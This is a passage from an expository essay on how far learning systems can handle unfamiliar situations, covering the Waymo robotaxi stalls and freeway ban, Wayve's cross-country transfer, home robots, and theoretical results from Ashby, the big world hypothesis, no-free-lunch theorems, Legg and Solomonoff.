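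The company's percentages don't measure how the stops affected other people. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA)'s summary of a March 2026 public hearing, people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars obstructed the emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. The agency also writes that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this is probably the number of stops, since only 829 cars were in the area.

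Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure". According to an analysis by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were blocking others. To clear such a jam, someone may have to move particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats every car as independent.

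Waymo says it has since added an alert for staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. Waymo can also mark a whole region as blacked out. One of its product managers explains in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) that cars in such a region no longer need to contact a human at a dark signal. Marking the region works like disclosure in the AGNI study because it gives the cars a diagnosis they had not made.

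Koopman argued in *Cyprus Mail* that regulators should respond to the blackout by requiring proof that the cars can also cope with an earthquake. In its next decision, the Commission required less. Huneycutt (2026), in *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, approved an expansion of the service in August after the Commission's staff had asked Waymo for its procedures in major disruptions. The approval means that Waymo's passenger safety plan met the Commission's requirements. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), not the Commission, decides whether the cars drive safely enough. No later outage of similar size appears to have tested the remedy.

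### Closed roads and other recurring surprises

Roadworks are more common than power cuts. LBC's *Transport Secretary discusses London trials of self-driving Waymo cars amid California ban* lists several times when Waymo's cars drove past signs for closed ramps and into construction areas in California and Arizona. In June 2026 the company recalled 3,900 cars because of a software problem that could lead them into closed construction zones on freeways. On 5 November, three of its cars drove into another construction zone.

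The DMV then banned Waymo from California's freeways. Auto Express' *Waymo takes autonomous taxis off US motorways* (2026) quotes the agency's description of an "imminent hazard to public safety" and reports that in another incident, a car tried to get past a moving roadblock formed by the highway patrol. Waymo also withdrew from freeways in the rest of the country. In all these cases the road looked much as usual but was no longer open to traffic. It isn't publicly clear whether the November incidents had the same technical cause as the recall. If they did, the repair targeted a known type of change but missed some of its forms.

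Even a holiday can cause problems for self-driving cars. Popa (2026), in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*, describes cars that ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco on the holiday, and one that drove over a lit firework and caught fire.

Waymo also reports that its cars had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than an average human driver over 220 million miles. That figure is compatible with all these failures because most of those miles were ordinary driving, so rare days with changed conditions hardly affect the average. Nobody has published comparable rates for human drivers and driverless cars facing the same closed roads or dark traffic signals.

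### Driving in another country

When a driver moves from Britain to the United States, the side of the road, the signs and some of the rules change, but most of the physics and much of other drivers' behaviour stay the same. The main evidence that learned systems can handle this kind of transfer, which some sceptics have considered out of reach, comes from Wayve, a British company that trains one driving model for use in many countries and vehicles.

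EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI* reports that Wayve first tried its British-trained model in the US without American training data, and it performed worse than at home. Performance improved fivefold after training on 100 hours of American driving, and the company reports a fortyfold improvement after another 400 hours. These multiples depend heavily on the measure used, and a system that starts badly can improve fortyfold and still be unsafe. Autonomous Vehicle International reports a more informative claim, that the model approached its British performance in cities and on highways after training on these 500 hours of data, which were collected over eight weeks.

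EVMagz reports Wayve's claim that performance in Japan doubled within a month, with local recordings making up only 1% of the data. Wayve also says that training on British, American and German data together improved driving in every region more than training on local data alone. If that is right, the model learned something useful about British roads from American recordings. This would be hard to explain if it had only memorised what to do on particular streets.

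Five hundred hours is still much more than a British tourist needs to adjust after renting a car in Boston. It is also a small addition to Wayve's training data, which Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world* puts at tens of petabytes (tens of millions of gigabytes). The tourist has far less driving experience but knows that the rules will differ, can read about them beforehand and can ask a passenger.

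In June 2025, Wayve presented a tour of 90 cities with a single model as evidence of "global generalisation" (Wayve, 2025). Its slides list Varese in Italy and Minato in Japan as absent from the training data, while Seattle and Vancouver had a little data from partners. The company calls the results early, and it selected and judged the drives itself. When Uber and Wayve began carrying passengers in London, Wayve's home city, in September 2026, a person still sat ready to intervene (Associated Press, *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets*, 2026).

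Waymo prepares for a new country more gradually. In an April post, Waymo (2026) says that its staff first drove tens of thousands of miles in London by hand, and that it used recordings of those drives to train its system in a simulated London. The software started driving on London's streets only after that, with specialists behind the wheel. The company had hoped to open a full service by September 2026, but Auto Express now expects it in 2027 because the necessary permit and official guidelines are missing. The delay is therefore little evidence of whether the system has learned to drive there.

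The two companies have shown that a learned driver can adjust to another country's rules with a modest amount of local data, provided that people collect the data first and supervise the early driving. They have not shown that it could manage without this help on its first day, which would be closer to the situation of an agent that finds its folder read-only.

### Robots in homes they have never entered

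Homes differ more than roads do, because no authority standardises how people arrange them. Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, studied this problem in *A Vision-Language-Action Model with Open-World Generalization* (2025). Its model, π0.5, controls a wheeled robot with two arms. Given camera images and an instruction such as "clean the kitchen", the model chooses a smaller step, such as picking up a plate, and produces the robot's movements.

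The company trained versions of the model on data from between 3 and 104 locations and tested them in homes not included in that data. Performance generally rose with the number of training locations. The version trained on 104 locations did about as well as a comparison model trained on data from the test homes.

In the first stage of the model's training, about 98% of the examples came from sources other than mobile robots doing housework, including other types of robot and images from the web. When the researchers left out the data from other robots, the model performed considerably worse. Even with all the data, it had trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles and with cupboards that were physically hard to open, and it sometimes opened and closed the same drawer repeatedly while putting things away.

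Its successor, described in *A VLA That Learns From Experience* (2025), also learns from its own attempts and from human corrections. The company reports that, in its own tests, this more than doubled the speed of work on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved the failures, and that the new model folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. Most of this progress is in reliability at tasks the robot has practised rather than in handling new kinds of task.

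### What variety in training covers

The case for varied training is strongest for terminal agents and robots, because researchers deliberately changed the variety of the training data and then tested the systems on new cases. Wayve's reports also support it, but they are weaker evidence because they lack a shared measure or an outside test. Together, these results make it hard to argue that training prepares a system only for settings it has already encountered.

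In each case, though, someone knew in advance what would vary. The robot's designers knew that homes differ and gathered data from a hundred of them. Wayve knew which country it would enter next. AGNI's changes are more diverse, but a single procedure generated them, and the improvement was smaller on tasks from another source.

The remaining failures also differ in how serious they are. A terminal agent that misdiagnoses a read-only folder usually wastes a few commands, and a robot that keeps opening a drawer wastes time. A driverless car can sensibly respond to uncertainty by stopping and requesting help, but this is safe only while few cars do it at once, staff can answer quickly and nobody needs the road. All three assumptions failed on the same evening in San Francisco. Waymo's own facilities had also lost power, and the company had begun sending cars back to its depots two hours before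 the requests piled up. AGNI breaks one assumption at a time, so it cannot measure how much harder adaptation becomes when several fail together.

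## Can a bounded set of methods cover an unbounded range of situations?

A person or program can learn only a finite amount, but an open-ended environment has no finite list of situations. How much this mismatch matters depends on what the agent has learned. A tourist with a phrasebook has a repertoire, a fixed list of ready responses, and gets stuck when the right sentence isn't in it. Someone who knows a few thousand words and the grammar has also memorised a finite amount, yet can produce sentences that nobody has used before. Similarly, a terminal agent that kept repeating a failed command had exhausted its repertoire, while one that restored write access to the folder had combined familiar commands into a response to the new problem.

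### The limits of a fixed list

In the 1950s, W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and an early figure in cybernetics (the study of control and feedback), worked out a limit on what a fixed set of responses can control. Suppose a machine has to keep a tank of water at one temperature. Ten different disturbances can occur, warming the water by 1 to 10 degrees in one-degree steps. The machine has four settings, each of which cools the water by a fixed amount. If it uses the same setting against two different disturbances, the water ends up at two different temperatures. Four settings that handled two disturbances each would cover only eight of the ten, so at least one must handle three or more. The water can therefore end up at three or more temperatures, and the machine cannot fully control it. Settings that cool by 2, 5, 8 and 10 degrees achieve the minimum of three, leaving the water at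 the right temperature or one degree above or below it.

Ashby called this the law of requisite variety. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an entry on the website Principia Cybernetica, gives the general form:

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

V is variety, which here means the logarithm of the number of possibilities. E stands for outcomes, D for disturbances, R for responses, and K for buffering, which is whatever absorbs disturbances before anyone has to respond. In base 2, the tank has V(D) = 3.32 and V(R) = 2. Without buffering, V(E) is at least 1.32, which corresponds to 2.5 outcomes, so in practice there are at least three. If the tank itself evens out errors of one degree, four settings are enough.

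An agent also has to know which disturbance it faces. If the machine could only distinguish large disturbances from small ones, it could usefully employ at most two of its settings, and at least five final temperatures would be possible. In *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems*, Ashby (1958) connected his law to Claude Shannon's theorem about how much error a correction channel can remove.

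The law assumes that the same response to different disturbances produces different outcomes, but this is often false. Pulling over works for a flat tyre, a smoking engine and a dizzy spell. Principia Cybernetica gives the example of a bacterium that can only increase or decrease its random movement. It finds food and avoids poisons of many kinds by moving more where conditions are bad and less where they are good. A small repertoire can therefore cover an unlimited number of situations if they all allow the same few solutions, but not if new situations keep requiring new ones.

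### Building responses from parts

An agent that can combine its actions has far more responses than it has individual actions. Four basic actions in sequences of ten give 4¹⁰, or about a million, different behaviours. Ashby's law still applies, but each sequence now counts as a response. Since the agent can always make its sequences longer, the number of possible behaviours has no fixed limit. The crew of Flight 232 steered by combining changes of thrust in this way.

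The agent is limited by the time it takes to find the right sequence, rather than by which sequences it can express. At 1,000 trials a second, it can try every sequence of ten steps in about 17 minutes. There are about 1.1 trillion sequences of twenty steps, and trying them all would take about 35 years.

Knowledge and feedback can greatly shorten the search. If the agent knows enough to rule out two of the four actions at every step, only 2²⁰ twenty-step sequences remain, and it can try them all in 17 minutes. If the agent learns after every step whether that step was right, it needs at most 4 × 20 = 80 trials. Even 80 trials are too many, though, if the first mistake is fatal.

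### General methods and specific knowledge

AI researchers have long disagreed about how much of this help must be specific to the problem. Allen Newell, one of the field's founders, used the term "weak methods" for strategies that assume very little about a problem. Examples include generating possible solutions and testing them, and means-ends analysis, which finds a difference between the present situation and the goal and picks an action that reduces it. Such methods apply almost anywhere, but they search slowly when they have little knowledge to guide them. Newell argued in 1969 that methods generally lose power as they gain generality. *A Universal Weak Method* (1983), by John Laird and Newell, proposed a single mechanism that could behave like any of the weak methods, depending on the knowledge of the task available to it.

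Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum concluded in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987) that high competence comes mainly from specific knowledge. Feigenbaum had worked on DENDRAL, a program that inferred molecular structures from laboratory measurements. It used chemists' rules to discard most of the possible structures, just as the agent with four actions could ignore two of them at every step.

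Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, drew the opposite lesson from the field's history. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argued that building human knowledge into programs helps at first, but that the general methods of search and learning eventually do better because they can use ever more computing power. His examples included chess and Go. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that successful learning systems still depend on human design. For instance, image-recognition networks owe much of their success to a built-in assumption that an object is the same thing wherever it appears in a picture.

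The video-game experiments partly support Brooks. EMPA, with its built-in assumptions about objects and contact, learned most of the 90 games far faster than DDQN, which lacked them. But GPT-6 Astra also learned unfamiliar games quickly, and it presumably acquired most of its knowledge of objects through training. This fits both Sutton's view that learning can supply the necessary knowledge and the view that fast learners need a lot of knowledge, wherever they get it.

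In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch calls people "universal explainers". He argues that just as a computer with a small set of instructions can run any program, given enough memory and time, a mind that can invent and criticise explanations can understand anything that anyone can understand. He does not think such explanations come from generalising over past experience, so a lack of similar cases would not stop a universal explainer. He also believes that a suitable computer program could be one.

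Deutsch's claim is about what people can eventually understand, with no time limit. This makes it hard to test, because he can always attribute a failure to understand to a lack of time or effort. It also offers little reassurance in an emergency. The co-pilots of Flight 447 were surely able to understand a stall, but they ran out of time.

### A world bigger than the agent

Even a good method has to work with limited memory. In *The Big World Hypothesis and its Ramifications for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Khurram Javed and Sutton start by observing that many agents are far smaller than their environments. Abel and Herrmann (2025), in *Beyond the Markov Property*, quote them as saying that the difference is often "orders of magnitude". A summary of an earlier talk by Javed, in Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023* (2023), explains that such an agent cannot represent the best way to behave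 even with infinite data. It has to use an approximation, and it should keep changing that approximation as its circumstances change, even if the world's laws stay the same.

Anna Koop's experiments show how this works in a very small world. Koop (2008), in *Investigating Experience*, simulated an agent that wanders at random among twenty positions, ten of them black and ten white. From time to time it looks at the colour of its position, after predicting how likely it is to be black. Its whole memory is one number, w, which gives a predicted probability of y = 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ). After each look, the agent updates its memory:

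new w = old w + α(s − y)

Here s is 1 for black and 0 for white, and α determines how strongly the agent reacts to a single observation. If α gradually shrinks, the agent settles on a probability of 50%, which is the best fixed answer but no better than guessing. Its average loss, a measure of prediction error, is 0.69. With a large α, the agent's prediction follows its latest observations instead of the long-run average. This works much better because the agent usually stays in one region for a while.

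| How often the agent looks | Loss of the best fixed prediction | Loss when the agent keeps adapting |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of steps | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| 50% of steps | 0.69 | 0.24 |
| 20% of steps | 0.69 | 0.45 |

Only the agent's position in this world changed. The benefit depended on recent observations being informative, and it shrank as the agent looked less often. When α was very large, the agent became overconfident and did worse than with the fixed prediction.

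Koop also reports a more realistic test, which first appeared in Sutton, Koop and Silver's *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments*. Two programs played Go on a 5 × 5 board. One had learned from many games which patterns of stones are generally good. The other started each game untrained and learned during play by simulating how the game might continue from the current position. The second program won most games, although it spent less time learning overall. The first program had learned, for example, that the centre is usually a good place to play, but in some positions only a move near the corner wins. A program that combined both kinds of learning, as long-term and short-term memory, was stronger than either.

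### The formal argument

Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, state the argument in terms of information. Let H be everything that has happened so far, U whatever the agent has kept of it, and X the next observation. I(A; B) is the mutual information between A and B, meaning how much knowing one of them tells you about the other. The agent's memory is limited:

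I(H; U) ≤ c

The next observation is useful to the agent if it reveals something about the later future that the agent could not already predict from U:

I(X; future | U) > 0

This can remain true forever even if I(X; future | H) is zero, meaning that an observer with perfect memory would learn nothing more about the future from X. For example, a courier who can remember only twenty streets in a city that never changes has to relearn some streets whenever the deliveries move to another district, while someone who remembered the whole map would have nothing left to learn. If an agent stops learning, U stays the same, so the agent misses the useful information in every new observation and makes avoidable errors.

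The exception is an environment where every part of the past is equally informative about the future. Replacing an old memory with a new one then gains nothing, so a limited agent may as well stop learning. Kumar and colleagues say that such environments do not reflect reality. This is plausible for driving or housework, where what happened a minute ago usually matters more than what happened on a random day last year, but it is an empirical assumption and not part of the proof.

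They also propose Rule 110 as an environment with fixed laws that is too big for any finite agent. It is a row of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. A table with eight entries contains all its laws, yet with the right starting pattern Rule 110 can carry out any computation. An agent that sees only part of the row would need to know the rest to predict perfectly. In a small test, deeper neural networks predicted better, and the error fell roughly as a power of their depth. In the simplest such relationship, ten times the capacity leaves a tenth of the error. Any particular error would therefore come from a shortage of capacity that more capacity could fix, but every finite agent would still make some errors.

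The argument requires an agent to keep updating what it carries with it, but its parameters don't have to change. In the black-and-white world, a program with a fixed rule could do well by storing the last colour it saw and predicting it again. A language model with frozen parameters likewise keeps updating U as long as new information enters its input or its notes. The big world hypothesis gives engineers a reason to extend that memory or to resume training, though continued training may cause a network to lose its ability to learn.

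### An agent inside its world

Another argument starts from the fact that agents are part of the world they try to predict. In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) consider an agent that is itself a pattern within a larger computation, like a machine built from cells in Conway's Game of Life. The agent occupies a finite part of this world, so some behaviour will be beyond it however much it grows. A complete model of the world would also have to include the agent and its model. *Embedded World-Models*, from MIRI, a research institute that studies the theory of AI agents, argues that this self-reference makes a fully accurate model impossible in a certain sense.

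Lewandowski and colleagues also prove that an agent does worse if it stops learning, but only for an agent with an unusual goal. They call this goal interactivity, and define it as

K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour | past behaviour)

where K is the length of the shortest program that produces the behaviour. Interactivity is high when the agent's future is complex but its past makes that future predictable. In the version that a program can actually pursue, the agent earns credit for predicting better than it would have done if it had stopped learning. An agent that stops therefore scores zero by definition. The theorem does not show that a delivery robot or a chess program must keep learning to do its job well. Lewandowski and colleagues suggest that high interactivity indicates an ability to learn other goals, but they present this as speculation.

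### When a simplified model is enough

An agent can have a very incomplete model of the world and still act well. A driver doesn't need to know the chemistry of petrol, and people's rules of thumb sometimes work better because they ignore information. *Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (Dong, Van Roy and Zhou, 2021) illustrates this with a program that runs a service station. Each customer pays $1 on arrival. Slow service is free, and fast service costs $0.50 per time step. Fewer customers come if any of the last dozen had to wait long, but the program has no model of this. It stores only whether a customer is present and estimates of how well each action has paid.

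Two simpler programs, designed to estimate the demand for faster service, never switched from slow to fast service. Dong's program, which rates actions it has rarely tried optimistically, eventually learned that fast service was worth the cost, although it had no concept of reputation.

Dong and colleagues also prove a general result for this kind of program. The time it needs to approach its long-run performance depends on the complexity of its own simplified description and on how long it takes to evaluate the best strategy it can represent, but not on the complexity of the world. How far it ultimately falls short of the best possible performance depends on the distortion, which is how badly its description misrepresents the value of its actions. A small program can therefore handle a vast world if a short description captures what matters for its decisions.

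However, the designers gave the program its description, and the theorem does not explain how to find a good one or what to do when a new situation makes it misleading. If the program had to decide whether to accept an unfamiliar type of fuel, information about whether a customer was present would not help. The guarantee also assumes that mistakes are recoverable. It uses a number τ for each strategy, such that

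|average reward over the next T steps − long-run average| ≤ τ / T

whatever has happened before. If an explosion can close the station permanently, no finite τ will satisfy this condition for a profitable strategy, and the guarantee becomes empty. So the reply to the big world hypothesis is strongest in environments where an agent can afford to experiment.

### What follows for people

Human brains are also finite and belong to the world they model, so these limits apply to people too. Devereaux and Koppl (2024), in *The use of knowledge in open-ended systems*, reach a similar conclusion about participants in an economy. In their framework, the beliefs of an observer inside an open-ended system can never fully match the truth, so people have to keep revising their theories. The most demanding kind of novelty requires changing the theory itself, rather than adding an item to it or updating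 the value of a known quantity. Devereaux and Koppl argue that random trials, rules of thumb and even aesthetic preferences can be as useful as logic in the search for a new theory.

People manage despite these limits partly because much of the world can be simplified. The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram connects abstract concepts with "pockets of reducibility", parts of the world where a shortcut replaces a detailed calculation. His example in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* is "big cats", a concept that is useful if one statement holds for all big cats. Writing and cooperation let people use more knowledge than one brain can hold, but a society is still smaller than the world that contains it.

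Deutsch can accept all this, because a universal explainer may have unlimited reach without knowing everything at once. People are limited in size too, so limited size alone cannot explain why a machine fails where a person succeeds. A sceptic could instead argue that training produces only repertoires, or methods that search too slowly. AdA's experiments with new combinations of objects and Astra's plans for unfamiliar games count against the claim about repertoires, at least in worlds built from familiar kinds of parts.

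## What do mathematical proofs rule out for any learner?

Tests on games, computers and roads show only what the tested systems could do. A mathematical proof covers every system that meets its assumptions, including systems nobody has built, so in principle it could show that a limit is intrinsic. Some philosophers have read one group of proofs, the no-free-lunch theorems, as a more radical version of David Hume's eighteenth-century doubt that past experience can justify any expectation about the future. The mathematics is sound, but people disagree about whether its assumptions fit the world real learners work in.

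### When every answer is equally likely

David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem, published in 1996, concerns cases a learner has not yet seen. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates it with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, so there are eight kinds. A learner that has tried six kinds and found them all bad must guess whether each of the other two is good or bad, which leaves four possible answers.

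| Truth about the two untried kinds | Mistakes if the learner expects both to be bad | Mistakes if the learner expects both to be tasty |
|---|---|---|
| Both bad | 0 | 2 |
| Only the first tasty | 1 | 1 |
| Only the second tasty | 1 | 1 |
| Both tasty | 2 | 0 |

If the four answers are equally likely, every learner makes one mistake in two guesses on average, however it reasons from the first six bowls. The theorem generalises this to any yes-or-no problem in which all ways of labelling the unseen cases are equally likely. Every learning algorithm then has an expected error of 1/2 on those cases.

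This applies even to procedures that seem sensible, such as cross-validation, in which a researcher hides part of the data, tries several methods on the rest, and picks the one that best predicts the hidden part. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) imagines a second researcher who always picks the method that predicts the hidden part worst. The two researchers do equally well on new cases when their results are averaged over all possible problems.

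The result depends almost entirely on the premise that the four answers are equally likely. If they are, the first six bowls carry no information about the other two, and a million bowls would carry none about the next. Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that this premise amounts to assuming that learning is impossible.

Wolpert doesn't claim that the real world is like this. He uses the equal weighting as a tool for studying a more general formula:

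expected performance = Σ P(f) × (performance on f)

If P(f) is the probability that the world presents problem f, a learner does well on average only if it is good at problems for which P(f) is high. It isn't enough to answer that some problems are more common than others, because uneven probabilities could also favour the scientist who picks the worst method. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert must justify his own weighting, and they doubt that it makes sense to assign probabilities to possible worlds at all.

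They defend a weaker claim that needs no average. Any method that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another method would do well. Every such method therefore has an inductive bias that suits some situations and not others. They don't see this as grounds for general scepticism, because many standard methods also need the user to supply a model, such as the assumption that the data lie near a straight line, and theory can show that these methods make good use of whatever model they receive. In an unfamiliar situation, though, someone still has to choose the model, and no way of choosing it from data alone will always be right.

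### Why simplicity helps

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that real problems share a simplicity that a single learner can exploit. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. A few words of code can print a million zeros, but the shortest program that prints the results of a million coin tosses is almost certainly about as long as the results themselves. At most one string in 512 can be shortened by ten bits or more. So if all labellings are equally likely, a learner will nearly always face one with no pattern to find.

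Goldblum and colleagues found that real labels are very different. They trained networks on photographs and on tables of data, then used the networks to compress the correct answers. If a model p predicts the labels Y from the inputs X, storing the model together with corrections to its predictions is enough to recover every label:

K(Y | X) / n ≤ CE / ln 2 + [K(p) + 2 log₂ K(p) + c] / n

On the right, CE is the model's average prediction loss, n is the number of examples and c is a small constant. The CE term is the space per example needed to store corrections to the model's predictions. The other term is the space needed to store the model itself, which becomes negligible per example as the data grow. The networks compressed most of the datasets far more than would be possible with random labels. When labels are random, a model of limited size can't do appreciably better than guessing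 once there are enough examples.

The networks were also biased toward simple patterns in data they were not designed for. When the researchers rearranged tables about airline delays and clicks into pictures, networks designed for photographs learned them well enough for the researchers to prove a useful limit on their error. Even untrained language models with random parameters gave higher probability to simple continuations of number sequences.

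These results help explain why similar networks succeed with text, images and tables. Wolpert's standing reply to such arguments is that they assume a world where short programs are more probable, and so are consistent with his theorem. Both sides can be right, since the theorem requires a bias and the experiments identify one that has worked. But the experiments used ordinary datasets, and Goldblum and colleagues distinguish their question from failure on out-of-distribution cases. If a driver has known only dry roads, the simplest rule that fits all their past braking does not show how the car will brake on snow.

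### A sequence that defeats any given predictor

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Shane Legg (2006) constructs a world in which a chosen learner always fails, instead of averaging over worlds. The learners are programs that read a sequence of 0s and 1s and predict the next bit, with unlimited computing time, memory and data. Each sequence is one that some program could generate. A learner has learned a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes on it.

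Simple predictors can learn some very complex sequences. One that always answers 0, for example, learns a million random bits followed by endless zeros. But no predictor can learn every sequence, because anyone who has the predictor's program can build one that defeats it:

1. Run the predictor before any bits have appeared, and make the first bit the opposite of its prediction.
2. Run it on that bit, and make the second bit the opposite of its new prediction.
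3. Continue in the same way forever.

Take a predictor that names whichever bit has been more frequent so far, and 0 if there is a tie.

| Bits so far | Prediction | Next bit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 (tie) | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 (tie) | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |

The defeating sequence is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. The predictor gets every bit wrong, although the pattern is simple. A slightly richer predictor, which starts with two 0s and then repeats the bit from two places back, makes only one mistake on this sequence. But it gets every bit wrong on 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0 and so on, which a predictor that looks four places back would learn easily. However the predictor is improved, some other sequence defeats it.

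Guessing at random doesn't solve the problem, because the sequence can always continue with the bit the predictor considers less likely. The predictor then does no better than a coin flip.

Legg then works out how complex a powerful predictor has to be. To generate the defeating sequence ω, a program needs a copy of the predictor p and a few fixed instructions that reverse its answers. So, for some constant c,

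K(ω) ≤ K(p) + c

Now suppose that p can learn every sequence of complexity up to n. It never learns ω, so the complexity of ω must be greater than n. It follows that

K(p) > n − c

A predictor that can learn every sequence up to a given complexity must therefore be about that complex itself.

Legg builds such a predictor, which runs every program of up to n bits and looks for one whose output matches the sequence so far. Some of these programs get stuck and never produce another bit, so the predictor needs a rule for when to stop waiting. Legg gives it the number h of programs that will keep producing bits forever. Before each prediction, it waits until h programs have produced enough output, then follows one that matches. Wrong candidates eventually drop out. Storing h takes about n bits, which accounts for nearly all of the predictor's complexity. The theorem therefore rules out simple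 universal predictors but leaves powerful ones possible.

They may be very hard to find, because no general procedure can calculate h. Legg also proves that beyond a certain complexity, on the order of 1,000 for reasonable choices of mathematical system, nobody can prove that any particular predictor has this power. He expects people to develop very general predictors mainly by experiment, which is largely how companies develop language models now.

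### Do trained parameters count?

Whether a language model is simple in Legg's sense depends on what we treat as the predictor. If it is the finished model, its parameters count toward its complexity. Seven billion parameters of 16 bits each take up 112 billion bits, although they can often be compressed, so the shortest description may be much smaller. The theorem doesn't rule out such a model learning very complex sequences, but it doesn't guarantee that the model can, since a file of random numbers is also complex.

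If the predictor is instead the program that trains the model, and the training data are the beginning of the sequence, K(p) is much smaller. This program will fail to predict some fairly simple sequence, however much of that sequence it reads. The two descriptions are consistent. Training can put a lot of information from the data into the model, but on that sequence, none of this information ever helps it predict the next bit.

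A learner encounters its defeating sequence only if something in the world does the opposite of what it predicts at every step. A very crude predictor can encounter one by coincidence, as the majority predictor would when predicting the alternation of day and night. A sophisticated predictor would most plausibly encounter one when facing an opponent who has a copy of it. Legg's construction is therefore more worrying for contests with an adversary than for forecasting weather or doing housework.

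Legg also describes a simple predictor that learns every sequence whose first n bits take fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute, once n is large enough. After reading n bits, it runs all programs of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each and predicts the next bit using the first program whose output matches the bits read so far. A sequence that no simple predictor can learn must therefore be practically impossible to compute. But this predictor is itself extremely slow, and after 100 bits it could need about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps for the next prediction. Computing time is thus the more serious obstacle for a real learner, as it is in the separate argument that learning human-like behaviour is intractable.

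### The ideal predictor that no computer can run

In the lamp example, the learner became certain of a false rule because its list contained no rule with a fan. Ray Solomonoff proposed a method in 1964 whose list contains every rule that a program can express. It gives a program of length L bits a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so each extra bit halves the weight. For a sequence x observed so far, let M(x) be the total weight of all programs whose output begins with x. Then

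probability that the next bit is 1 = M(x followed by 1) / M(x)

Solomonoff induction discards programs that contradict the evidence and gives the most weight to the short ones that remain. According to Legg, it rapidly learns to predict any computable sequence optimally, including sequences with a random element.

When there is no random element, the method learns so fast because it can make only a limited number of bad predictions. The programs are coded so that their weights add up to at most 1, which means M(x) starts at 1 or less. If the shortest program for the true sequence has K bits, its weight of 2⁻ᴷ always counts toward M(x), so M(x) never falls below 2⁻ᴷ. Each time the method gives the correct next bit a probability of 1/2 or less, M(x) falls by at least half, so this can happen at most K times. With a 20-bit rule, it can happen at most 20 times, even if the sequence never ends.

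The limit on the number of mistakes doesn't determine when they happen. Suppose a sequence follows one pattern for 1,000 steps and then switches to another. A single program can produce the whole sequence, but it has to be longer than a program for the first pattern alone because it must also specify the switch. Solomonoff's method would probably fail to predict the switch and recover soon afterwards. So even an ideal learner with an enormous range of hypotheses can't foresee every change, though it won't keep making mistakes because of the same one.

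No program can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly. If one could, Legg's construction would produce a computable sequence on which the program was wrong at every step, but Solomonoff's method makes only a limited number of mistakes on any computable sequence. The practical obstacle is that no general method can tell whether a program that has printed nothing for an hour will ever print the next bit. Usable approximations, such as methods based on file compression, learn some complex sequences but not others.

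### Succeeding wherever success is possible

Some worlds can't be learned at all, so it is perhaps unreasonable to demand a learner that succeeds in every world. Hanneke (2017), in *Learning Whenever Learning is Possible*, asks for a learner that succeeds in every world where some learner could. Cases arrive one after another, and their frequencies may shift over time. A fixed but unknown function determines the correct answer to each case, without noise. The loss from any single mistake is bounded. A learner succeeds if its average loss approaches zero in the long run, whatever the unknown function is.

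| What the learner receives after training | Is there one method that succeeds wherever any could? |
|---|---|
| Nothing it can learn from, because it is frozen | No, if there is a continuous range of possible cases |
| New cases without their answers | Yes |
| New cases, with the answer after each prediction | Yes |

Hanneke proved the first two results and offered $5,000 for an answer to the third question. Blanchard (2022), in *Universal Online Learning*, found a simple variant of the nearest-neighbour method. The ordinary version copies the answer from the most similar past case, but it can fail because it may keep relying on the same misleading case. Blanchard's version deletes a past case once it has served as the nearest neighbour twice, which is enough for it to succeed wherever any method could.

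A learner can succeed for every possible function only if new kinds of case become rare. When the learner gets feedback after each prediction, Blanchard's condition is that the number of kinds seen in the first T cases must grow more slowly than T, however we divide the possible cases into kinds. New kinds may keep appearing forever, with, for example, 1,000 after a million cases and 10,000 after a hundred million. But if one case in fifty always belongs to a new kind, no method can succeed for every possible function. Hanneke's condition for learning without feedback is stricter, requiring that the share of all future cases that belong to kinds absent from the first n approach zero as n grows.

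These conditions make the sceptic's argument about open-ended environments precise. If an environment keeps producing new kinds of things at a steady rate, and the right responses to them can be anything at all, no amount of experience will be enough. But the right responses in the real world are not completely arbitrary. For example, a vehicle that nobody has seen before still can't drive through a wall. A learner whose bias captures such regularities can do well even when new kinds remain common, because it doesn't need to learn every conceivable function.

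Blanchard's simple method is consistent with Legg's theorem because Legg's sequences don't meet Blanchard's condition. In these sequences, the next bit can depend on the entire history. Every history is longer than the one before, so if we treat each history as a case, every case is new.

Hanneke showed that for each world that meets the stricter condition, some frozen method succeeds, but no single frozen method succeeds in all such worlds. As in the argument about big worlds, a language model that keeps earlier cases in its input doesn't count as frozen, at least until its memory fills up.

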